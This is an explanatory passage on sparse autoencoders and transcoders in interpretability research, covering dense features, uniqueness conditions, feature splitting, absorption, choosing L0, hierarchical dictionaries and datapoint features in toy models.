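A sparse method suits a network only if most of what the network represents is rare. The main argument that it is rare comes from the data. Klindt and colleagues point out that an image contains only a few of the objects that images can contain. For text, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the similar example of a headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon. The headline involves tennis, two players, a final, England and a decisive win, but almost none of the other things a headline could be about.

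However, trained SAEs also contain dense features, which Sun and colleagues define as features active on more than 10% of tokens. Some researchers suspected that these were an artifact of training and added penalties to remove them. To test this, Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense features from the activations of a late layer of Gemma-2-2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features, the new SAE still learned dense features. Dense features therefore seem to come from the activations rather than from the training.

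Many dense features also have recognisable functions. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text, which helps a model predict where a sentence will end. Others, in early layers, respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs but not to words such as "the" and "in". Close to the output, some features raise or lower the probability of large sets of tokens that mostly start with the same letter. The one for "R" is active on 16% of tokens. Another pair tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token, and removing it made the model more confident. This effect was much smaller when the researchers froze a step that rescales the activations, so the model probably uses this step to adjust its confidence.

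Dense features are few, but they make up a noticeable share of the features active on an average token. In the layer that Sun and colleagues examined for initial letters, 21 letter features made up 20% of the dense features, so there were about 105 dense features. The average L0 is the sum of all feature densities, so 105 features with densities above 0.1 contribute more than 10 active features to the average token. An L1 penalty also discourages dense features, because it applies whenever a feature is active. It applies to the "R" feature about 120 times as often as to a feature that is active only on Arabic script.

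Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Some of the pairs arise because an SAE's coefficients can't be negative. It therefore needs two opposite features to represent a single quantity that can be positive or negative, and one or the other is active nearly all the time. Dense features don't refute the premise that most of what a network represents is rare, but they do show that sparsity is the wrong assumption for a minority of features that the network uses constantly. Sun and colleagues suggest that future SAEs could set aside part of their capacity for these features.

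### How sparsity can single out a decomposition

Accuracy alone does not single out one decomposition, as Zhao shows with a two-coordinate example. Suppose the activation vectors are (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the features are f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0, 1). Rotating the features by 45 degrees gives g₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and g₂ = (−0.71, 0.71). If we allow negative coefficients, the rotated features reconstruct the vectors just as well, since (3, 0) = 2.12 g₁ − 2.12 g₂. But L0 rises from 1 to 2, and L1 rises from 3 to 4.24. When every activation vector lies on one of two axes, only features along those axes can describe each vector with a single coefficient.

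This works only because the data already have a sparse pattern. If the activation vectors formed a round cloud, both coefficients would nearly always be non-zero, and the average L1 would be the same for every rotation. Sparsity would then give no reason to prefer one pair of features to another.

When a layer has more features than dimensions, even a known dictionary can describe the same vector in several ways. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements, gives conditions under which only one of these descriptions is sparse. Suppose that a layer has M dimensions and that at most K of N features are active on any input. Klindt and colleagues give the condition for recovering the coefficients with high probability as

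M > C · K log(N/K)

where C is a constant. With C = 1 and natural logarithms, a million features with 100 active need about 920 dimensions, and ten million features with 100 active need about 1,150. A million features with 1,000 active need about 6,900. The number of active features therefore matters much more than the size of the dictionary. The directions also have to be different enough. Zhao puts this in terms of coherence, the largest overlap between any two directions, which has to be small compared with 1/K.

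The condition doesn't help us choose between shared and composed features, though. For the four-digit numbers, K log(N/K) is 4 ln 10 with single digits, 2 ln 100 with two-digit blocks and ln 10,000 with one feature per number. All three are the same number, about 9.2, so a layer with enough dimensions for one of these codes has enough for the others.

Compressed sensing also assumes that we know the feature directions, which an SAE has to learn. Peng and colleagues proved a uniqueness theorem for this harder case. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K out of M features, and they add two conditions:

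- **Separation:** No combination of up to 2K directions nearly cancels out. More exactly, its length is at least a fixed fraction of the length of its list of coefficients. Two different codes with K active features then can't produce the same activation vector.
- **Richness:** Every set of K features occurs together on some inputs, and their strengths vary freely enough that no finite collection of smaller subspaces contains all the cases.

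Under these conditions, no other exact and well-separated dictionary can use fewer than K active features per input. A dictionary with fewer than M features must use at least 2K of them on some input. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, this person needs a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk. Composed features therefore stop reducing the number of active features when their parts also occur separately.

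The four-digit numbers don't meet the richness condition, because two different thousands digits never occur together and each digit always has the same strength. This is why giving each number its own feature leaves only one feature active at a time, whereas using digit features requires four. Many real attributes also have values that exclude one another, such as singular and plural. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the case where it is hardest to choose between factored and composed features.

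Identifiability theory is about when data determine the variables behind them. Klindt and colleagues cite a theorem that if the data arise in a certain way and a network trained to classify objects reaches the best possible loss, its activations are a linear function of the underlying variables. But the theorem assumes that the layer has as many dimensions as there are variables, and in superposition it has fewer. We therefore can't simply use this theorem to show that the variables are there and compressed sensing to extract them. Even in the best case, as Zhao notes, the order of the features is arbitrary, their scale is a matter of convention, and no method based on reconstruction can reliably separate two features that always occur together.

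### Dictionaries that change between training runs

If sparsity singles out one decomposition, repeated training runs should find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

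Only 42% of features were shared between training runs of an SAE with about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M, a small language model. For an SAE with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in another run responded to stray characters inside longer words.

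Agreement was higher among SAEs with an L1 penalty than among TopK SAEs, which keep only the K largest coefficients. Earlier studies had found agreement above 90% for smaller L1-trained SAEs on GPT-2. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains why the choice of encoder matters. An SAE that uses ReLU can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the others. A TopK SAE can separate concepts by their angle, but it uses the same number of features for every input, so it works poorly when some concepts take up more dimensions than others. Two SAEs can therefore be equally sparse and accurate but find different concepts, because their encoders suit different arrangements of concepts.

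One reply is that the training is at fault. Paulo and Belrose trace the disagreement to the shape of the loss, which has many separate low points where training can settle. This is compatible with a single best decomposition that training often misses. Klindt and colleagues also cite a proof that an SAE's simple encoder can't recover sparse codes as well as theory allows, which they suggest might explain some of the instability. The premise could therefore still hold in principle, but this gives someone with a trained SAE no way to tell which of its features belong to the best decomposition.

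Peng and colleagues offer more direct evidence. In their theory, a dictionary that is too small to hold all the true features should find the most common ones, and larger dictionaries should keep them. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,000 features had matches in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,000 features. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, while the components from principal component analysis mostly had no overlap and never more than 15%. So sparsity seems to lead different SAEs to many of the same common features. These results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose, who also found that smaller dictionaries agreed more. The rarer features in a large dictionary are still likely to depend on the training run.

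Even so, agreement between SAEs doesn't show that the network uses the features they share.

### Grouping features afterwards

Suppose an SAE has one feature for "Dogs" and another for "dogs". If the later layers respond to both in the same way, we can treat them as one. Jason Gross proposes merging features like this to shorten proofs about how well a network performs. He treats each SAE feature as a case and merges the cases that the network doesn't distinguish, such as two capitalisations of a word or two synonyms. In his view, any network that generalises must have such cases, since it can handle new inputs only by treating them like ones it has seen.

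A good reason to prefer features that are too fine over ones that are too coarse is that we can merge fine features. We can combine "Dogs" and "dogs", but if a dictionary has only "English text", we can't recover them without going back to the activations. If a later neuron gives equal weight to "red square" and "red circle", we can add the two features to get "red". Similarly, we can put the 5,000 number features that a test for evenness takes as input into a single group.

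But which features belong together depends on which later neuron reads them. A neuron that reads the thousands digit treats 7341 and 7342 alike, while a neuron that reads the units digit does not. If we merged only the features that every later neuron treats alike, we might not be able to merge any of the 10,000. To recover the 40 digits, we have to group the features separately for each later neuron and let the groups overlap, which is already an analysis of the next layer's computation.

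Rare features also provide little evidence for how to group them. In a sample of 100,000 four-digit numbers, each single-digit feature is active about 10,000 times, but each number feature is active only about 10 times. If a number never occurs in the sample, the SAE gets no training signal to learn a feature for it, so there is no feature to group.

To explain a network one feature at a time, we also have to check that the features don't change one another's effects. As Jason Gross explains to Filan, the work of checking all the pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Going from 4,096 features to 131,072 makes the dictionary 32 times larger and the work 1,024 times greater. With one feature per number, no two features are ever active together, so there are no interactions to check. But we then have 10,000 separate cases to explain, which is the input-by-input approach that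 decomposing into parts was meant to replace.

Jason Gross is also cautious about how far merging can go. He expects that merging two capitalisations would leave a useful guarantee about a large model's performance, but that most interpretability findings more complicated than "the network treats these cases the same" would make the guarantee worthless.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

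All this assumes that we can recover the network's own features once we have found the right groups. Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq doubt this, and argued at Apollo Research that interpreting activations alone may be doomed. They distinguish features of the activations, which describe patterns in a layer's activation vectors, from features of the model, which the network's own computations use. One way to define features of the model is to choose the decomposition with the simplest graph of which features affect which others. Training an SAE on one layer uses no information about that graph.

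In one of their examples, a layer of ten neurons takes in a number x, and the next step needs x². No single neuron computes x², but one weighted sum of the ten approximates it, and the network uses only that sum. Only the layer's outgoing weights distinguish this sum from other directions in the ten-dimensional space, so an SAE, which is trained on the neurons' activations, would probably find different directions.

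Merging features that the network treats alike doesn't solve this. Suppose the SAE learned one feature for values of x near 1 and another for values near 3. The first should contribute about 1 to the result and the second about 9, so the network treats them differently. To recover x², we would have to weight each feature by its contribution, which we can find only by looking at how the next step uses the layer.

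Grouping can also fail because a dictionary that is finer than the network's own features on average can still be too coarse in important places. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine activation vectors that lie along a curve. An SAE describes the curve with 500 short segments, while the network uses 100 features that are coarse in most places and very fine in a few important ones. For example, if each SAE segment covers 0.2% of the curve and the network uses 50 of its features for an important 1%, each of those 50 covers 0.02%. Ten of them then fit inside one SAE segment, so no grouping of the 500 segments can recover them.

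If the network's two inputs happen to lie on a complicated curve in every example, an SAE can devote many features to that curve even if the network treats the inputs as independent. These features would describe real patterns in the data and might look meaningful to someone studying the network, but they would play no part in its computation.

Commenters on the argument defended sparse decompositions in two ways. One accepted that a single layer's activations are not enough, but thought they were still a very good place to start because they form a fairly simple space that contains everything the network needs for its prediction. Another argued that "red square" and "red circle" are the right underlying features broken down differently, and that we can put them back together using their effects on later layers.

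Bushnaq replied that the same defence would apply to raw neurons. The neurons describe a layer's activations without the reconstruction error of an SAE. Every direction the network uses is some combination of them, so they too contain the right features, broken down differently. We could also recover those features by studying what later layers do. But in his view, recovering the features is the whole purpose of a decomposition, and anyone who needs information about later computation to do it has conceded that activations alone are not enough.

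This defeats the argument that a sparse dictionary is a good starting point because it contains all the information, but not the argument that sparse features are easier to read. The second commenter answered that it is much harder to tell from neurons which concepts a network represents, and that knowing the concepts would be valuable even without knowing how the network organises them. But the commenter was often sceptical that SAE features are readable enough to reveal those concepts. So the disagreement is partly about evidence. The sparse dictionary is a useful starting point if people can work out the network's computation more easily from SAE features than from neurons.

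Changing a feature and watching the output doesn't show that the network uses that feature, because a direction that is merely close to one the network uses would also have an effect. However, Chughtai and Bushnaq's examples are simple constructions, and one of the two agreed that they are not conclusive. The examples prove that the two kinds of features can differ, but not how often they do in a large language model.

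### A modest claim and a strong one

The argument supports the modest claim that sparsity is a useful first step much better than it supports a stronger one. Sparsity gives us features that we can read, test and then revise as we learn how later layers use them. For this purpose, a sparse dictionary only has to save more work than it creates, so it doesn't matter much if another training run would have produced a somewhat different one. Paulo and Belrose take a similar view when they call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition".

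The strong claim is that the sparsest accurate decomposition is the one the network uses. Even a perfect uniqueness theorem would not establish this, because it would concern only the activation vectors. Suppose two networks have the same activation vectors for the numbers 0000 to 9999. In one, the next layer only tests whether the number is even. In the other, it looks up a separate fact about each number. An SAE receives the same vectors from both networks, so it can't distinguish them. If it finds one feature per number, it may be faithful to the network that looks up facts, but it is far too fine for the one that tests for evenness. The sparsest decomposition can also be too coarse, as in Bushnaq's example of a network that computes with 81 composed features when 18 factored ones would be sparser.

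## What sparse dictionaries find as they grow

Whether sparsity is a useful first step depends on what trained dictionaries contain. Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has and how strongly training limits the number active at once, and both choices affect what it contains. Increasing either one usually makes features narrower, but it can also produce features that mix separate concepts or stay off when their concept is present.

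### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the activations of the same small language model. Similar features formed clusters, and these clusters contained more features in larger dictionaries, which the researchers called feature splitting. One cluster responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of ordinary characters. The 512-feature dictionary had one base64 feature, which seemed to be active on every token of such strings. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three, which together covered about the same tokens, and the 16,384-feature dictionary had many more.

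Of the three features, one responded more to letters and another to digits. The third followed no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. It turned out to respond to base64 that encodes readable text. In this case, the larger dictionary revealed a distinction in the model that nobody had thought to look for.

Split features can also differ in their effects on the model's predictions. In the 512-feature dictionary, a feature for "the" in mathematical text raises the probability of general terms such as "denominator" and "remainder". The 16,384-feature dictionary has a version for machine learning, which raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra, which does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". Features can also merge between one dictionary and the next, so the splits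 don't form a tidy tree.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, and that a smaller dictionary summarises that set. If so, choosing the wrong size does little harm. But an unlimited dictionary could also have one feature per input, so the conjecture depends on something stopping features from splitting that far.

### Learning combinations

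*Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* gives a less favourable explanation of splitting. The model may have separate features for "the", "mathematical prose" and "topology", and a larger dictionary has room for more of their combinations. The many context-specific features for "the" would then come from the SAE, not the model. With enough of them, the SAE might not need a feature for "the" on its own.

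Combinations can also take the place of rare features. Suppose an SAE can learn only three features, and the model has two common ones, A and B, and a rare one, C. All three are at right angles and have strength 1. With the loss from earlier and λ = 0.4, an input with both A and B has a loss of 0.72 if the SAE uses two features and 0.53 if it uses one combined feature. An input with C has a loss of 0.36 if C has its own feature and 1 if it doesn't. The combined feature therefore lowers the loss by 0.19 each time A and B occur together, and leaving out C raises it by 0.64 each time C occurs. If A and B occur together more than about 3.3 times as often as C, the SAE gets a lower total loss by learning "A alone", "B alone" and "A with B", and leaving out C.

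*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tested this idea on data with known features. Each input had, in effect, one of two colours and one of two shapes, with all four combinations equally common. A small network compressed these four features into two numbers. It placed the two colours in opposite directions along one line and the two shapes in opposite directions along a perpendicular line. The researchers then trained SAEs on the pairs of numbers.

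Nearly all the SAEs learned combinations such as "red square", which are the diagonals between the lines. When colour and shape always had the same strength, only one of five runs at the main settings found any of the original features. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly. Varying the learning rate and the penalty by a factor of 100 made little difference.

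Commenters objected that nothing in these data shows that the colours and shapes are the true features. If every input has one of each, someone could have generated the same points from the diagonals. On this view the SAEs succeeded, because they found four directions that describe the data well.

This objection is weaker for a further experiment, in which 75% of the inputs had only a colour or only a shape, so most of the points lay on the two original lines. The SAEs found the original features more often, but still not reliably. Sparsity doesn't seem to explain the failures. If every feature has strength 1, the original features give an average L1 of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25, while the diagonals give 1.41 on every input. The original features would therefore have had the lower penalty, and the SAEs that missed them had probably got stuck in a worse solution. In a comment on the experiments,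 Till similarly noted that few SAEs in the first one had found the exact diagonals, which would have given the lowest loss. He suspected that the cause was the tiny size of the model.

Till proposed an extra penalty on features that point in similar directions. A commenter on his post tried the penalty on a one-layer model with 8,192 features, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at about the same L0. The penalty didn't help in the toy model, because the four diagonals are just as far apart as the four original directions.

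### Absorption

Some splits are fairly harmless. If "starts with L" becomes one feature for capital L and another for lower-case l, both are easy to find and we can add them together. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a more troublesome kind of split, which it calls feature absorption. A feature appears to represent a general concept, but stays off on some examples because a more specific feature activates instead.

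An example shows why. Suppose "animal" and "elephant" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and both have strength 1 when present. Elephants appear in 5% of inputs and other animals in 20%. Since every elephant is an animal, the activation vector for an elephant is the sum of both directions. With one feature for each concept, an elephant needs two active features and any other animal needs one, so the average L1 is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.30.

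The SAE can instead point its elephant feature along the sum of the two directions and switch off "animal" for elephants. To do this, the encoder subtracts the elephant component from the animal component, which gives 1 for other animals and 0 for elephants, so the "animal" feature now represents only animals other than elephants. The reconstruction is still perfect, but each elephant now uses one feature, with a coefficient of 1.41. Average L1 falls to 0.05 × 1.41 + 0.20 = 0.27, and average L0 falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

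The SAE can also reach this solution gradually. Let δ be the share of the animal direction that the elephant feature takes over, so that "animal" has a coefficient of 1 − δ on elephants. If we let the elephant direction grow longer and keep its coefficient at 1, the average L1 is

0.05 (2 − δ) + 0.20

which falls steadily as δ goes from 0 to 1. Chanin and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the specific feature never occurs without the general one. Every small step towards absorption lowers the loss, so training tends to keep going in that direction.

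Absorption takes up no extra room in the dictionary. An elephant is always an animal, so a feature for "elephant and animal" can replace the one for "elephant". A feature for "red square" does take extra room, because red things are not always square and the SAE may still need separate features for "red" and "square".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with the same frequencies and two additional, unrelated features. An SAE with four features recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbed pair and left the unrelated features intact. Varying the strength of the general feature made the absorption partial. When both features in the pair had strength 1, the SAE's general feature had a coefficient of 0.22, which fell to zero when the general feature's true strength was 0.75.

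They then looked for absorption in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, using the first letters of words. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words, but on "short", a feature for variants of that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction overlapped only slightly with that of a linear probe for initial S (a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's), but it was about five times as strongly active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the part of the feature along the probe's direction, switching it off had no significant effect.

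To measure how common this is, the researchers looked for words that a linear probe classified correctly but that activated none of the SAE's features for that letter. They counted a case as absorption if one other feature overlapped with the probe's direction and switching it off had a clearly larger effect than switching off any other feature. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe got right. All of the hundreds of SAEs they tested showed some absorption, and the rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, since it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed concept or where the main feature is still weakly active.

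Absorption therefore makes it risky to conclude from an inactive feature that its concept is absent. This matters most when using a feature to monitor a model for something like deception. A feature that has a sensible label and is active on most examples of a concept may still miss the examples that have their own features.

More recent work has looked at the opposite case, where a general feature replaces several specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, also call this absorption. Suppose that k related concepts, such as kinds of fruit, are active at once, and that each differs from their shared direction by an amount α. If the penalty is λ for each active feature, separate features cost λk. A single shared feature costs λ plus an error of α²k. The shared feature is therefore cheaper when

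λ > α² k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active concepts and 0.375 for three. In synthetic data, the change occurred within 15% of the predicted point in all 30 settings tested. So sparsity pressure can push a dictionary towards features that are too general or too specific, depending on which concepts occur together.

### Setting L0 too low or too high

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that L0, the number of active features, has a correct value, and that an SAE learns the wrong features if L0 is too far from it. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice in which using fewer active features somewhat lowers accuracy.

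If L0 is too low, mixing concepts lowers the reconstruction error. Suppose features A and B are at right angles with strength 1, half the inputs with A also contain B, and the SAE can use only one feature per input. An SAE feature that points exactly along A has a squared error of 0 when A is alone and 1 when B is also present, which averages 0.5. If the feature tilts about 32 degrees towards B, the errors become 0.28 and 0.11 and the average falls to 0.19, so minimising the loss mixes a good deal of B into the feature for A.

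Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this in a toy model with five features, two of them active on average. One of the five tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 found all five. They started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, and its learned versions of the other four features tilted towards the one they tended to occur with. When that feature instead tended not to occur with the others, they tilted away from it. This could be a serious problem for language models, because so many concepts rarely occur together. For example, a feature for French poetry might include a negative component along the direction for Harry Potter.

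In a larger toy model, with 50 features and 11 active on average, an L0 of 5 affected every feature in the dictionary. With an L0 of 18, the SAE still found many correct features but mixed others together. Starting with too low an L0 also did more lasting damage than starting too high. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training found the correct features, while one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 still had many wrong features at the end.

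Better training would not solve this problem. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an average squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training moves away from it. Researchers often compare SAEs by their error at a given L0, and here they would reject the correct one. Premise 3 of the argument for sparsity compares equally accurate decompositions, but when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not among the most accurate.

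To find the right L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest training SAEs at several values and comparing the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of feature directions. Mixing raises this average because the mixed features share components. In the toy model, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. For language models, they also used a measure based on how the activations project onto the feature directions, which rises sharply when L0 is too low. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the rise began just below an L0 of about 200. Sparse probes, which are classifiers that read only a few SAE features, also did best around this L0 across more than 100 tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they are too sparse by this standard.

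An L0 of 200 is only a rough guide. In the first-letter experiments, Gemma Scope features matched the letters best at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second, though this was only one narrow task. In one layer of the same model, an L0 of 750 seemed to make some features cleaner while mixing others, so different features may need different limits. The method also assumes that the true features are nearly at right angles. "Red" and "red square" have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so if a network used both, the measure of overlap would penalize the correct dictionary.

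A dictionary that is too small causes similar mixing. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with fewer features than the data has merges parts of correlated features, and that this gets worse as the dictionary shrinks. Chanin et al. think that SAEs for language models are almost certainly too small in this sense. So we can't avoid the problems of large dictionaries just by using small ones.

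### The search for canonical units

If there is one correct dictionary, we might expect larger SAEs to converge on it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its features can't be broken down further). They trained eight SAEs of different sizes with the same sparsity penalty on one layer of GPT-2 Small. The table shows four of them, with average density calculated as L0 divided by dictionary size.

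| Features | Average L0 | Average density | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 4.6% | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.4% | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 0.36% | 1.46 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 0.045% | 1.14 |

The largest dictionary has 128 times as many features as the smallest and less than half the error, but its L0 is slightly higher. In the four-digit number example, L0 fell as the dictionary grew because every dictionary represented the same information. A larger SAE also represents information that a smaller one leaves out, which takes more active features.

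Leask and colleagues separated these two effects by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If a feature had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller SAE, adding it usually reduced the error, so they classed it as novel. If the similarity was higher, adding the feature usually increased the error, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice. They instead used these features to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE. Adding novel features raised L0, and swapping the others lowered it on average.

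Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the 768-feature SAE. One novel feature responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel features to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. The remaining 879 features outnumber the smaller SAE's 768, so some of them must share a counterpart, as we would expect from splitting. Others resembled several of the smaller SAE's features at once, which suggests that they were combinations.

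To see whether features could be broken down, the researchers trained a second SAE, or meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of a large SAE. It represented each direction using about four of its 2,304 meta-features. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The feature for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The researchers also gave a language model descriptions of a feature's meta-features and asked it to pick the feature out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

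The meta-features closely resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing them with their nearest equivalents from such an SAE made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Many features in large dictionaries therefore seem to be partly combinations of features from smaller ones.

This is good evidence that the larger dictionary isn't made of indivisible units, but not that the meta-features are the real units. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the feature directions. The rest could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, and a network that stores facts about Einstein may well need a separate feature for him. The meta-SAE also limits how many of its features can be active at once, so those features may be combinations too.

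Leask and colleagues don't rule out that canonical units exist, but they recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, which is still partly trial and error. When they used single SAE features to classify text in eight datasets, the best size depended on the dataset. In two tests of removing one concept without affecting others, larger dictionaries generally did worse. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, so they can't say whether the pattern continues.

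### Dictionaries built for hierarchies

Some newer methods try to keep general and specific features in the same dictionary. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are the best known. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) put the features in a fixed order and choose a series of increasing sizes, m₁ < m₂ < … < m. The first m₁ features must reconstruct the activation vector by themselves, as must the first m₂, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Researchers can keep the sizes the same throughout training or draw new ones at random for each batch.

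This can increase the loss from absorption. Suppose "animal" is among the first m₁ features and "elephant" comes later. If "animal" is active on an elephant, the first group misses only the elephant part, for a squared error of about 1. If "elephant" has absorbed "animal", the first group misses both parts and its error is 2. With the penalty used earlier, replacing two features with one reduces the penalty by only 0.19, so absorption no longer lowers the total loss. But this depends on the order of the features. If both are in the first group, every group can still reconstruct elephants perfectly with the absorbed pair. Drawing the group sizes at random should help, because it puts a boundary between more pairs of features.

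*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs tend to do best, or nearly best, at sparse probing and at removing chosen concepts or misleading correlations, and that their performance holds steady or improves as the dictionary grows. However, the same useful features may not appear in every training run or at every level of sparsity. The first group of features is itself a small dictionary, so it is likely to merge correlated features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso used their analysis of this problem to propose an improved version.

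*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) instead changes the encoder, which ordinarily scores all the features at once, to use matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing. Matching pursuit picks the feature that best matches the activation vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what remains. Suppose that "animal" is the direction (1, 0, 0), "elephant" is (0.71, 0.71, 0) and "lion" is (0.71, 0, 0.71). If the activation vector for some other animal is (1, 0, 0), scoring each feature separately gives "elephant" and "lion" false scores of 0.71 each. Matching pursuit picks "animal" first and nothing remains, so the other two stay off.

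Matching pursuit lets specific features share a direction with a general one without causing false activations, but it doesn't by itself prevent absorption. If the activation vector for an elephant lies along (0.71, 0.71, 0), matching pursuit picks "elephant" first and "animal" stays off. The result still depends on which directions the SAE learns. Matching pursuit is also a stronger encoder, which again raises Bricken and colleagues' concern about finding features that the network itself can't access.

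Another approach is to build pairs of general and specific features into the dictionary. Earlier methods looked for such pairs by checking whether one feature was active only when another was. This check can miss pairs affected by absorption, since an absorbed "animal" feature is never active together with "elephant". *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) adds a second condition, based on how the two features contribute to the reconstruction. Its SAEs learned considerably more of these pairs than existing SAEs and performed about as well as the best existing SAEs on several standard tests.

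## When sparsity pressure replaces the network's own mechanism

The specific features that cause absorption usually still respond to many inputs. At the extreme, a dictionary gives a single input its own feature. This is correct if the network also treats that input as a special case, for example by memorising it. But a dictionary can also learn such a feature for an input that the network processes like any other.

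This mistake matters more for transcoders than for SAEs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) argues that a readable and accurate description of a layer's activations won't mislead us, even if the computation remains hard to follow. But a transcoder imitates the computation, and it can produce the right output by a different method from the layer's, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. Olah demonstrated this with a very small network, and he calls the note very preliminary.

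### A feature for one input

The network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It computes each one with two neurons:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

If xᵢ is 0.6, the first neuron gives 0.6 and the second gives 0. If xᵢ is −0.6, the outputs are swapped. Each neuron responds to only one number. In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. Trained on this data, a transcoder with a sparsity penalty learned almost exactly the network's own neurons.

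Olah then replaced 5% of the examples with copies of a single input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra feature that added this to the output:

p · ReLU(s(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

Suppose s = 1 and b = 2. On p, the three numbers add up to 3, so the feature has a coefficient of 1 and correctly outputs p. If each number is non-zero a tenth of the time, the sum exceeds 2, and the feature turns on, for only about one in 48,000 of the other inputs. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The network has nothing like this feature, since it treats p the same way as every other input.

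The transcoder also rotated the ordinary features for the first three numbers so that they were off on p. Otherwise, p would have produced 2 in each of those positions instead of 1. For example, a feature could compute x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃ instead of x₁. This gives x₁ when the other two numbers are zero, and 0 on p. This is much like absorption, where "animal" is off for elephants, and it makes the feature less accurate on other inputs. If the input starts with (0.6, 0.6, 0), the rotated feature gives 0.3 for the first number instead of 0.6.

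The transcoder's total loss is lower despite these errors because p now needs one active feature instead of three. The average penalty falls by two features times the share of examples that are p, multiplied by the penalty's strength. This fits Olah's finding, from varying both the repetition and the penalty, that their product determined whether datapoint features formed. Both are necessary because a datapoint feature would rarely be useful without repetition, and using fewer features would have no benefit without a penalty.

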